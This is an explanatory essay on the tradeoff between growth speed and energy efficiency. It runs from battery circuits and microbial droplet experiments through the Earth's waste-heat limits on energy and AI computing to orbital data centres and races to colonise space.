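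Part of the reason is thermodynamic. Breaking down sugar releases usable energy. A cell can store some of it as ATP, but only the rest drives the reactions forward. If the cell stored all of it, the reactions would stop. Efficient pathways may also need more proteins, which take time and energy to build.

An electrical circuit shows the same conflict. Connect a battery of voltage V and internal resistance r to a device of resistance R. The current is V/(r + R), so the device receives

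power = V²R ÷ (r + R)²

The efficiency, meaning the share of the battery's energy that reaches the device, is η = R/(r + R). Substituting it gives

power = (V²/r) × η(1 − η)

This is largest when η is one half. A higher efficiency requires a larger R, which reduces the current so much that less power gets through.

| Efficiency | Power, as a share of the maximum | Energy delivered from a full battery |
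|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 36% | 90% |
| 99% | 4% | 99% |

Someone in a hurry would run the device at 50% efficiency, while someone with one battery and plenty of time would choose 99%.

### The maximum power principle

In 1922 the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka proposed that natural selection tends to increase the flow of energy through living things as long as some usable energy remains untapped, because organisms that capture more energy can leave more offspring. When the supply is limited, he thought, the advantage goes to organisms that use their energy most economically.

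In *Time's Speed Regulator* (1955), Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton made the stronger claim that natural systems tend to settle at the efficiency that gives the most power, which is always below the highest possible efficiency. In the simplest cases they analysed, the efficiency at maximum power is 50%, as in the battery circuit. Ecologists now call their claim the maximum power principle.

Many ecologists dispute the maximum power principle. Selection acts mainly on how many offspring individuals leave, which doesn't necessarily maximise the energy flowing through an ecosystem. The principle is also hard to test, because its supporters can measure power at the level of a cell, an animal or a whole forest and get different answers. Living slowly is also a successful strategy. Kempes and colleagues note that much of the Earth's biomass grows at rates close to zero.

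The 50% figure depends on an energy source that supplies more current when resistance falls. But a leaf of fixed area receives the same sunlight however much it converts, so the leaf that converts the largest share gets the most power. Speed and efficiency conflict only if an organism can take in energy faster by wasting more of it. Lotka's version, which makes an exception for limited energy supplies, is therefore easier to defend than Odum and Pinkerton's.

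### Shared flasks and private droplets

In 2001 Thomas Pfeiffer, Stefan Schuster and Sebastian Bonhoeffer modelled competition between two kinds of cell that live on the same sugar. Cells that burn sugar completely get around 30 ATP molecules from each glucose molecule, while cells that ferment it get only two directly but can process it much faster. In a well-mixed environment, the fast, wasteful cells take over, even though the same sugar could have supported a larger population of efficient ones. Efficient cells can survive if cells stay near their relatives and sugar spreads slowly, because then most of the sugar they save feeds their own kind.

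Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013) later tested this in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*. They grew *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese, in tiny water droplets suspended in oil. Each droplet started with a single cell and its own supply of sugar. After the cells had grown, the experimenters pooled them and spread them into new droplets. A cell that left more descendants in its droplet therefore founded more droplets in the next round, however slowly it had grown.

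*Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* describes a direct contest between two known strains. When sugar is plentiful, the ordinary strain gets two molecules of ATP from each glucose. A mutant that can't make lactate in the usual way gets three but grows more slowly. The ordinary strain won in a shared liquid, and the mutant won in droplets.

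Suppose the fast strain doubles every hour and the efficient one every 90 minutes, but the efficient one makes 50% more cells from the same sugar. (The growth rates are illustrative.) In a shared flask with plenty of sugar, one fast cell has 1,024 descendants after ten hours and one efficient cell has about 100. Now suppose each cell starts in its own droplet, with enough sugar to make ten fast cells or fifteen efficient ones. If the droplets stay closed until the sugar runs out, the ratio of efficient to fast cells rises by 50% each round, or nearly 60-fold over ten rounds.

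Timing matters as much as separation. After three hours, a fast cell would have eight descendants and an efficient one only four. Opening the droplets within about five hours would still select for speed. Efficiency wins only if the slower strain has time to use the remaining food before something else takes it.

Bachmann and colleagues also let new mutants evolve in droplets, which selected for strains with higher yields. The mutations changed how the cells took up glucose and which waste products they made. Strains with higher yields tended to grow more slowly. *The art of strain improvement of industrial lactic acid bacteria* points out that the mutants also couldn't ferment lactose, the sugar in milk, which made them of little use to dairies.

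### A bacterium that became faster and more productive

*Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli* (Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a newer experiment with a different result. The researchers passed *E. coli* through 53 rounds of droplets, roughly 300 generations. They expected the survivors to burn glucose more completely and release less acetate, a partly burned waste product. They tested 90 colonies and studied one evolved strain closely. That strain released as much acetate as its ancestor, and 25 more rounds produced no strain that stopped making acetate.

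The evolved strain nevertheless made 23% more cells, and these were 11% smaller. It produced 9 to 13% more total biomass, depending on the measure. It also grew 39% faster on glucose.

Unlike *L. lactis*, *E. coli* can eat its own waste. It first consumes glucose quickly and releases acetate, then lives on the acetate, so in a private droplet it loses little of the acetate's energy. Cells also shrink during the second phase, which lets them divide more often per gram of food. A mathematical model by Rabbers and colleagues predicts that this two-stage strategy leaves more descendants per unit of time than burning all the glucose at once.

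The result also shows that speed and yield don't always conflict. Part of the improvement came from repairing a defect in the laboratory ancestor, which had trouble making some of the building blocks of RNA and DNA. The repair let the strain grow faster and waste less. A design has to trade speed against efficiency only if it already does both about as well as possible.

Selection in the droplets favoured more cells, not more biomass per gram of sugar. Making smaller cells was one way to get more of them, so selection need not favour thermodynamic efficiency even when resources are private.

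### When saving pays

The experiments support the idea that a lineage gains from saving a resource if enough of what it saves reaches its own descendants to make up for slower growth. If a strain makes up 1% of the population in a well-mixed flask, and all strains eat equally fast, it gets back only about 1% of any sugar it leaves uneaten.

Most real environments lie somewhere between a flask and a droplet. Yeast cells break down some sugars outside their walls, and *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods* reports that in a well-mixed culture, only about 1% of the resulting simple sugar enters the cell that produced it. In a biofilm or a body, more of the benefit stays among relatives. Some conflict remains even in a body, where cancer cells also tend towards fast, low-yield metabolism.

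Droplets can also protect other kinds of restraint. *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* describes a community of two *L. lactis* strains that needed each other, one releasing glucose and the other breaking milk protein into usable pieces. A third strain ate both products and contributed neither. The paper reports that repeated growth in droplets increased the share of the two cooperating strains, because the third could grow only in droplets it happened to share with them.

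Scarcity can favour eficiency even when organisms share their food. When glucose arrives slowly, a bacterium can't take up more by running its metabolism faster, so it can grow faster mainly by getting more from the glucose it takes up. Rabbers and colleagues note that *E. coli* growing slowly on scarce glucose burns it completely. A crowded population therefore need not stay wasteful. But if some members can still take food from others, for instance by building better machinery for capturing it, they may gain more from that than from using food efficiently.

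### Does copying leave room for computing?

According to one argument from the theory of computation, a system must give up almost all its computing potential in order to reproduce. The argument uses the Busy Beaver function, which gives the largest output that any program of a given length can produce before it stops. This function eventually grows faster than any formula a computer could evaluate. If a replicator with an n-bit program must reserve k bits for copying itself, it has only n − k bits left for other work. At some program lengths, losing even one bit reduces the largest possible output by an enormous factor.

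The mathematics is sound but has little to do with real computers. Programs near the Busy Beaver limit would run for far longer than any physical machine could last, and their huge outputs need not be useful. Real computers run short of energy, time or hardware long before they run out of program length. A replicator can also make up the loss with k extra bits, which leave it as much program for other work as a machine that can't copy itself. The whole genome of *E. coli* holds about 9 million bits, a little over a megabyte, which a data centre could store at negligible cost.

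Copying competes with computing for energy. Machines that computed very little would soon outnumber machines that spent nearly all their power on computing if both shared an open energy supply. This tradeoff lasts only while growth does. Replicators can also build machines that never copy themselves, much as a growing animal builds neurons that no longer divide. A factory could copy itself for a few years and then produce only computers.

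### What does not carry over to machines

Unlike evolution, a designer can plan ahead. A machine could be designed to grow wastefully while energy was abundant and switch to efficient operation before energy ran short, even if no earlier generation had faced a shortage. *E. coli*, by contrast, switches from glucose to acetate only because its ancestors went through many cycles of plenty and hunger.

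Machines might also copy their instructions so accurately that variants that grow faster and consume more almost never appeared by accident. Bacteria cannot prevent such mutants, and a single one can start a takeover in a shared flask. Accurate copying wouldn't stop a rival from deliberately building a faster machine, but owners could agree to divide up a resource. That would keep their shares separate, as the oil does for the droplets, for as long as everyone kept to the agreement.

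The tradeoff between speed and yield in microbes mostly concerns how they get energy from food, so it doesn't show that efficient computing slows a machine's growth. Reversible computers do give up speed for efficiency, but engineers can often make ordinary chips both faster and more efficient, as happened with the repaired *E. coli*.

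## What would stop growth on a single planet?

Growth in energy use on Earth would have to stop even if energy were unlimited. Nearly all the energy that machines use turns into heat, and the planet can only shed more heat by getting warmer. Waste heat would seriously affect the climate in under two centuries if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, and in about six years if it doubled every year.

### How much heat the Earth can shed

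A planet loses heat by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, start from the condition that a planet at a steady temperature must radiate as much as it takes in:

absorbed sunlight + waste heat = constant × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvin, and the constant depends on the atmosphere. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 121,000 terawatts (TW). Adding 1% to that would take about 1,200 TW of waste heat, 60 times the 20 TW that people use now.

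Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the Earth could shed 1% more heat by warming by 0.25%. Most of its radiation leaves from cold air high in the atmosphere, so the planet as a whole radiates like an object at 255 K and would need to warm by about 0.6 K. Balbi and Lingam apply the same percentage to the surface temperature, 288 K, and get 0.7 K. Both figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would probably double or triple the warming.

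Spread over the Earth's surface, 1,200 TW is 2.4 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam put the present effect of human greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts per square metre and that of waste heat at 0.04. Waste heat of 1,200 TW, 60 times today's amount, would affect the climate almost as strongly as greenhouse gases do now, even if the energy came from fusion plants that emitted no carbon dioxide.

The climate would limit growth long before fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that fusing all the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans would release 1.6 × 10^31 joules. That would supply 1,200 TW for about 400 million years.

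### How soon growth would reach the limit

The table uses Balbi and Lingam's formula, without feedbacks, and counts from today's 20 TW.

| Warming | Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 K | 1% | 60 times | 180 | 29 | 6 |
| 6 K | 9% | 520 times | 275 | 45 | 9 |
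| 42 K | 72% | 4,400 times | 370 | 60 | 12 |
| 85 K | 181% | 11,000 times | 410 | 67 | 13 |

Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6 K is enough to make global biodiversity collapse. With warming of 42 K, the planet could enter a "moist greenhouse" state and start losing its water to space. Warming of 85 K would bring the average surface temperature to the boiling point of water.

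The physicist Tom Murphy made this kind of calculation well known, most recently in a 2022 article for *Nature Physics*. He assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, which multiplies it by ten every century, and finds that the surface would boil in about 400 years. Balbi and Lingam consider rates of 1% to 3% and conclude that even 1% would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years of the start of industrial growth. The exact assumptions matter little. If only a tenth of energy use turned into heat, growth at 2.3% would produce the same amount of heat just one century later.

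Nachtrieb and Smith bring the boiling point forward to 67 years from now. They assume that all energy use grows by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of electricity use in data centres. But data centres use only about 47 gigawatts, and growing at 15% from there, they would take 43 years just to match today's total energy use. The boiling point would then be about 110 years away. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if industry moved into space.)

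The astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams reached a similar date from the growth of computing. Their working paper with two colleagues, summarised in Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), estimates that computing used as much power as a five-millionth of the sunlight reaching the Earth and would need as much as all of it in about a century. That is 22 doublings, or one every four and a half years. If the power came from nuclear plants, heat would become a problem about 30 years before demand reached that level.

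The working paper suggests that this shortage could prevent AI from driving runaway technological growth, because AI would have to surpass people before the energy ran out. But a century is a long time in which to do that, and the first AI to surpass people would need a tiny fraction of the planet's energy. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), Laughlin and Adams see three ways to avoid the shortage: practical reversible computers, an economy that can grow without ever more computing, or an end to exponential growth.

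### Why solar power adds less heat than fusion

Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel adds heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have gone back into space. For a planet that reflects a share A of its sunlight and panels that reflect a share a, Balbi and Lingam calculate that

extra heat = power absorbed × (A − a) ÷ (1 − a)

The Earth reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight, so a perfectly black panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it absorbs. Fusion, fission and coal add a full watt for each watt they release. With ideal solar panels, people could use about 4,000 TW before adding 1,200 TW of heat.

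Real panels turn only part of the light they absorb into electricity. At 25% efficiency, a black panel adds 1.2 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A fusion plant that converted 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts, so solar would still add only about half as much heat. More efficient panels would add even less, because they would darken less ground for the same output.

The added heat also depends on where the panel is. Much of the Earth's reflection comes from clouds and ice, and the open sea reflects less than a tenth of the light that reaches it. A panel floating on the sea would therefore add very little heat, while one on pale desert sand could add more than the formula gives.

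Solar power on the ground is still limited. If perfectly black panels absorbed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they would supply about 170,000 TW and warm the surface by 27 K. Mirrors or power stations in space that sent more energy down would add new heat, as fusion does.

### Is heat the hardest limit to get around?

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, an independent researcher, expects a machine economy to grow until it runs short of natural resources. He estimates that the Earth could support about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 AIs for each person if the AIs were as energy-efficient as the human brain.

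A million watts for each of 8 billion people is 8,000 TW. Generating that much power with nuclear plants would warm the Earth by 4 to 5 K before feedbacks, while ideal solar panels would warm it by a little over 1 K. Shulman's estimate is therefore reasonable for very good solar power, but too high for nuclear power unless people accept a much hotter planet.

The podcast's introduction calls waste heat the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around. Shulman lists it alongside land and metals, and says heat would be the limit if nuclear plants supplied the energy.

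Engineers could raise the limit somewhat. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, sunshades in space and even moving the planet to a wider orbit. Blocking 1% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs would offset 1,200 TW of waste heat. Blocking all of it would offset only 121,000 TW, which is less than seven doublings of that amount, and would leave no light for plants.

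Machines could also tolerate a hotter planet than people can. If their owners accepted 42 K of warming, the machines could release 88,000 TW of waste heat, about six doublings above 1,200 TW. The limit therefore depends partly on which forms of life those in control want to preserve.

A country that used more energy would warm every other country, so limiting waste heat would require international agreement, as with greenhouse gases. Shulman suggests that states might receive heat quotas based on population, past economic contribution or both. Fast growth would leave little time to negotiate. If energy use doubled every year, it would rise from the level that causes 0.7 K of warming to the level that causes 6 K in only three years. The oceans warm slowly, so energy use could pass a dangerous level before thermometers showed it.

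### How heat would slow nanorobots that ate the biosphere

In Freitas's analysis of runaway nanorobots, heat limits how fast they can spread. If the nanorobots needed about 100 MJ per kilogram and worked at a pace that warmed the Earth by about 4°C, they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster nanorobots would produce more heat, which would make them easier to detect and stop.

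Warming of 4 K corresponds to about 7,000 TW of extra heat. Nanorobots that kept doubling until the end would exceed that level, because half of the consumption would happen during the last doubling. If they doubled every 12 days and released the same total heat, they would give off about 180,000 TW in the final 12 days, more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. To avoid detection, they would have to stop growing exponentially long before they had consumed most of the biosphere.

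The estimate depends heavily on how efficiently the nanorobots build. Freitas and Merkle put the energy needed for nearly reversible manufacturing at about 0.1 MJ per kilogram. Nanorobots that efficient could do the same damage in about 15 hours without causing any more warming. Inefficiency therefore provides some protection against runaway replicators, which would be lost as manufacturing became more efficient.

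The source of the energy also matters. Burning a kilogram of dry wood releases less than 20 MJ, so nanorobots that needed 100 MJ per kilogram could not convert the whole biosphere using only the energy stored in it. If they made up the difference with sunlight, they would cause less warming than if all their energy added new heat, because much of that light would have warmed the ground anyway.

### What efficiency is worth when heat is scarce

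Once an economy can release no more heat, its output depends directly on its efficiency:

useful output = heat budget × useful output per joule

A power budget of 1,200 TW could run 1.2 trillion AIs that each drew 1 kilowatt. Ho and colleagues think conventional chip designs could become 207 times as efficient, which would raise that number to about 250 trillion. At today's prices, however, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut the cost of AI computing by only about a tenth.

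A gain in efficiency raises output only once. A 207-fold improvement allows fewer than eight doublings, so an economy that doubles every year would use it up in under eight years. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy, so they could at most about double their output within a fixed heat budget. A planet at its heat limit could therefore keep increasing its computing for longer than its metal production.

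Reversible computers, which are a poor fit for a fast-growing economy, would also become much more useful, because producing less heat would matter more than needing extra hardware.

### Would greater efficiency reduce the heat?

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that AI could reduce humanity's total waste heat by making the rest of the economy less wasteful:

new total = present heat − heat that AI saves + heat from running AI

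For example, Zhu and Zhu estimate that planning better routes for the world's roughly 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. If both figures are right, the saved fuel would contain about ten thousand times the energy used for computing. They also expect savings from better management and fewer wars, but give no measurements of either.

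Savings like these could help with today's climate problem, but they would do little to postpone the heat limit. An economy close to that limit would consist almost entirely of things that do not yet exist, so even if AI eliminated all 20 TW of present energy use, it would free less than 2% of a 1,200 TW budget.

Zhu and Zhu themselves worry that people will use any savings to grow faster, which economists call a rebound effect. In the extreme case, known as the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency increases total energy use. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Zhu and Zhu think AI could strengthen the effect, because automated companies could reinvest their savings much faster than people do.

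The size of the rebound depends on energy's share of the total cost. Suppose each 1% fall in the price of computing raises demand by about 1.5%, and chips become twice as energy-efficient but cost the same to buy. Electricity is about 11% of the cost at today's prices, so computing would become 5.5% cheaper, demand would rise by 9%, and total electricity use would fall by almost half. If hardware were so cheap that electricity made up 83% of the cost, the price of computing would fall by about 40%, demand would more than double, and total electricity use would rise by about 12%.

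Complete rebounds seem uncommon in everyday uses of energy. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell 2007), a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, concludes that extra use of heating and cars in rich countries probably cancels less than 30% of the energy saved. AI may be different, since demand is growing quickly and new chips usually cost less and use less energy per operation. But the rebound from efficient chips is hard to measure, because AI companies would have wanted more computing anyway as their systems became more useful.

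Rebound matters most while energy use can still grow. Under an enforced limit on heat, total energy use could not rise, so greater efficiency would increase computing output without adding heat. Without a limit, efficiency could speed economic growth and bring dangerous warming sooner.

### Running short of elements

Some materials could run short well before waste heat reached 1,200 TW. Binder estimated how much of each element his thin solar film, with its cables and batteries, would need at different scales. The last column divides known reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

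| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Known reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 500 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

The first shortages look the easiest to solve. Only the light-absorbing layer needs caesium, and Binder expects that other designs could do without it. Seawater contains far more iodine than known reserves do, although extracting it would cost more.

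Copper is a bigger problem. By Binder's figures, reserves would run out at about 1,100 TW, and the larger total of known resources, 1,500 million tonnes, at about 1,700 TW. Covering all the world's land with panels would supply 6,000 TW, so these figures contradict Binder's statement that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the land. Aluminium could replace copper in many cables, though the cables would need to be thicker to carry the same current.

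Reserves are only the deposits miners could profitably use today, so they grow when prices rise or mining improves. Ordinary rock also contains copper, about 60 grams per tonne. Extracting a tonne of copper from it would mean processing about 17,000 tonnes of rock, compared with the 200 tonnes miners process now. If the energy needed rose in proportion, copper would take about 3,000 MJ per kilogram instead of 37. An economy could therefore get around many shortages by using more energy, but that would bring it closer to the heat limit.

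The table also assumes that almost nothing is lost when panels wear out. Binder's film lasts one year, so a system producing 1,000 TW would have to recycle its roughly 880 million tonnes of copper every year. Losing 5% each time would require 44 million tonnes of new copper a year, nearly twice what the world's mines now produce. Longer-lasting panels would reduce those losses, so durability, which matters little during rapid growth, would matter more once materials were scarce. The table also leaves out the metals needed for computers, robots and factories.

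### Moving computers into orbit

Computing is one of the easiest industries to move off the planet, because its product is information. Shulman suggests that computers in space could do research and send back only the results, such as designs for drugs.

Several companies have started work on data centres in orbit, mainly to get more sunlight and avoid waiting for power on the ground. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of solar-powered satellites carrying its AI chips, with two test satellites due by early 2027. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit that month. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Nachtrieb and Smith note that SpaceX described the plan as a step towards a civilisation that uses the whole output of its star.

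Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away by contact, so a satellite has to radiate all its waste heat. For a flat radiator that emits perfectly from both sides,

area = heat ÷ (2σT⁴)

where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per K⁴. At 300 K, each square metre sheds about 920 watts, so a megawatt of computing needs about 1,100 square metres of radiator, and a gigawatt needs just over a square kilometre. Real radiators need somewhat more, because they emit imperfectly and absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. Running the radiator at 350 K, which many chips can tolerate, would cut the area for a megawatt to about 590 square metres.

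The solar panels would need to be larger than the radiators. At 25% efficiency, a megawatt takes about 2,900 square metres of panels in full sunlight. Cooling is therefore a real burden but probably not the main obstacle. Doubling the efficiency of the chips would halve both areas, and much of the launch weight, for the same amount of computing, so efficiency is worth more in orbit than on the ground.

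Zhu and Zhu point out that rocket launches also heat the Earth, so a satellite must run long enough to offset the heat from its own launch. A large methane rocket burns fuel containing roughly 500 MJ of energy for each kilogram it puts into orbit. If the satellite used 50 watts per kilogram for computing that would otherwise have happened on Earth, it would offset the launch heat in about four months.

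A few satellites in low orbit would add too little heat to the Earth to matter, but industry on a planetary scale would need a higher orbit to escape the heat limit. A satellite with 25% efficient panels absorbs four watts of sunlight for each watt of electricity, and eventually radiates all four as heat. From 600 km up, the Earth fills nearly a third of the view in all directions, so roughly one of those four watts would reach it. That is about as much as a similar panel on the ground would add. At the height of geostationary satellites, about 36,000 km, the Earth fills only 0.6% of the view, so much less of the heat would reach it.

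Launching everything from Earth would also be difficult. At 50 watts per kilogram, 1,200 TW of computing would weigh 24 billion tonnes. Launching it all in one year would release an average of about 380 TW of heat. Spreading the launches over ten years would reduce that to 38 TW, still almost twice humanity's present energy use. An industry of that size would do better to build its computers from material on the Moon or asteroids.

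## What limits expansion through space?

For a civilisation that can use most of its star's output, the speed of light limits expansion far more than energy does. Such a civilisation could collect enough energy in a few hours to send probes to every galaxy they could ever reach, but the probes would take billions of years to reach the farthest ones. Efficiency matters more if rival groups race each other.

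### From Mercury to every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 study makes the strongest case for abundant energy. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, turn the metal into thin mirrors and put the mirrors into orbit around the Sun. The mirrors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining, until the whole planet has been used and the mirrors form a Dyson swarm around the Sun.

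"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that taking Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors would take 31 years, with most of the planet's mass removed in the last four. The estimate assumes that a third of the collected sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, and that half of the material is suitable for the swarm. It also assumes that processing each batch and placing it in orbit takes five years.

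Construction time limits this plan more than energy does. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of mirror provides about 3,000 watts of usable power. Replacing it means lifting about 8 kg of rock at 9 MJ per kilogram. The mirror supplies the energy for its own replacement in less than three days, while construction takes five years. By the formula for factory delays, making the mirrors a tenth as efficient would slow the swarm's growth by 37%, and doubling the construction time to ten years would slow it by 44%.

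The finished swarm then powers the launch of the probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a weight guessed from what seeds and acorns can do. Fixed launchers accelerate the probes, for example coilguns, which push a projectile along a track with magnetic fields. Each probe therefore carries fuel only for braking, but this fuel is still nearly all its weight. A fusion rocket needs about 15 tonnes of fuel to stop a 30-gram replicator from 80% of the speed of light.

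| How the probe brakes | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
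| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

(A probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it down, which works only for the most distant galaxies.)

These times allow for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because some will hit dust on the way. A replicator that arrives builds another swarm and launches probes at the stars around it, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star.

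### How wrong could the estimate be?

If launching took 1,000 times as much energy, the six hours would become 250 days. The 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980, weighs 17 million times as much as the 30-gram one, yet collecting the energy to launch it would take only 11,400 years, a tiny delay compared with the journey. Rocket efficiency matters more than most other factors, because a less efficient rocket has to carry extra fuel to slow down the fuel it carries. Halving the energy that a fission rocket gets from its fuel would make each probe about 300 times heavier. Even so, the time needed to collect the energy would rise only from half an hour to about six days.

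The six hours, however, is only the time needed to collect the energy. Launching 1.5 billion fusion probes in that time would be unrealistic, because it would mean about 70,000 launches a second. Even accelerating at 10,000 times the Earth's gravity, a probe would need more than an hour, and a track four times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to reach 80% of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg don't design the launcher in detail, though they mention lasers and particle beams as alternatives. Building and using the launchers could well take longer than collecting the energy, but this doesn't defeat the argument, because spreading the launches over thousands of years would hardly delay arrival.

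Dust could cause much more trouble. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

probes per galaxy = e^(distance × probe's cross-section × density of dangerous dust)

For the farthest galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, the exponent is about 3.4, so each galaxy needs 31 probes. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would be 34 and each galaxy would need about 700 trillion probes. Launching that many with antimatter rockets would take more than a year of the swarm's entire output for each galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency their weakest assumptions, and accept that this much dust would make it hard to get beyond our own group of galaxies.

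### Why exponential growth has to stop

More energy cannot move the frontier faster than light. If the frontier advances at a steady speed v for a time t, then

reachable volume = (4π/3) × (v × t)³

growth rate of the volume = 3 ÷ t

The volume inside a frontier moving at constant speed grows by 3% a year after a century and 0.03% a year after ten thousand years. Each doubling takes 26% of the time already elapsed, so the next doubling after year 10,000 takes 2,600 years. The growth rate doesn't depend on the frontier's speed. A frontier that moves ten times as fast encloses a thousand times as much space, but in any given year its volume grows by the same percentage.

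An economy that keeps growing exponentially will eventually outgrow the territory it can reach. If it grows by 1% a year and gets a fixed output from each star, its frontier would have to move faster than light once its territory exceeded 300 light-years in radius. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses this limit, which the engineer Colin McInnes called the "light cage".

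Freitas and Merkle show how a population of probes would shift from growth limited by copying time to growth limited by how fast the probes spread. Their probes multiply at 0.2% a year, corresponding to a copying time of 500 years, and spread at 10% of the speed of light. At first, copying time is the limit because the probes can reach more stars than they can use. With 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, roughly the density near the Sun, they would run short of stars after about 8,000 years, when they had filled a sphere 800 light-years in radius containing nearly nine million stars. Their growth rate would then fall from 0.2% to about 0.04% a year.

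Probes that copied themselves in ten years would run short of stars much sooner, but after 8,000 years the two populations would be about the same size. Growth would slow further once the frontier reached the edges of the Milky Way's disc, which is only about 1,000 light-years thick. The probes could then spread mainly sideways, and their population would grow at a rate of 2/t.

Copying time still matters if the probes travel in short hops, because it reduces the speed of the frontier:

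average speed = length of hop ÷ (travel time + copying time)

If a replicator travels at 10% of the speed of light and stops for 500 years after each hop to copy itself, its average speed is 1.7% of the speed of light with hops of 10 light-years and 9.5% with hops of 1,000 light-years. A more efficient replicator that copied itself sooner would therefore expand much faster if its hops were short, but only slightly faster if they were long.

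The longer a system has been expanding, the more years of further expansion a given gain in computational efficiency equals. Getting a hundred times as much computing from each star would raise total output as much as another 36,000 years of expansion if the system had been expanding for 10,000 years, and as much as another 3.6 million years if it had been expanding for a million.

### What happens in a race

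Armstrong and Sandberg imagine one civilisation carrying out one plan. The economist Robin Hanson considers many independent groups competing for stars that belong to whoever arrives first. In Hanson (1998), *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a colony grows at a star for a while, then spends its resources on launching "seeds", which found new colonies elsewhere. Waiting longer gives the colony more resources for seeds, but they leave later. The number that survive is

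surviving seeds = colony's resources ÷ (cost of a seed × number launched for each one that arrives)

Hanson finds that, at the leading edge, the number of surviving seeds each colony can expect settles at one. A colony that could expect two could send its seeds out a little earlier or a little farther and still have a surviving descendant, which would then be ahead of its rivals. Over many generations, colonies that do this take over the frontier.

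Such colonies would use far more resources to make tougher seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, and the risk is the same for every light-year, then halving that risk lets one in a million survive. A colony could therefore use up to a million times as many resources on each seed without reducing the number that survive.

Racing colonists would therefore care about efficiency only if it helped their seeds leave sooner, travel faster or survive longer. They would want to move on, so they would gain nothing from computers that got more computation out of a star over billions of years. Similarly, when bacteria share a flask, those that grow fast usually outcompete those that use food efficiently. Hanson expects the colonists to leave behind any resource that gives a slow return, perhaps including most starlight.

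Efficient factories and launchers, however, could determine which lineage expands fastest. Suppose a colony's resources double every year and each hop takes 1,000 years. A lineage that halved the resources needed to make and launch each seed could leave each star a year earlier. This would speed up the frontier by only 0.1%, but after a million hops the lineage would be a million years ahead.

Colonists in a race can sometimes do better by delaying their launch. Hanson finds that if the risk per light-year is constant, colonists at the leading edge should not launch until growth at home begins to slow. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) describes two groups racing to a star 200 light-years away. One uses 80% of a solar system's resources at once and arrives after 240 years. The other could travel at only 55% of the speed of light if it left immediately, and would take 361 years. If it first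 gathers resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214 years. It can win only if it spends between seven and 40 years gathering.

Sandberg doubts that a race would use up much of the universe, because each increase in speed costs more than the last. If a group can turn mass directly into energy, and makes a fraction f of its mass into probes and the rest into launch energy, then

speed = speed of light × √(1 − f²)

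Using half of the available mass as launch energy accelerates the rest to 87% of the speed of light, and using 90% accelerates it to 99.5%. At higher speeds, the thin gas between the stars becomes a serious hazard. It would heat a cube one metre across to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. Once two competing systems reach the practical speed limit, extra energy lets them launch more probes but not faster ones.

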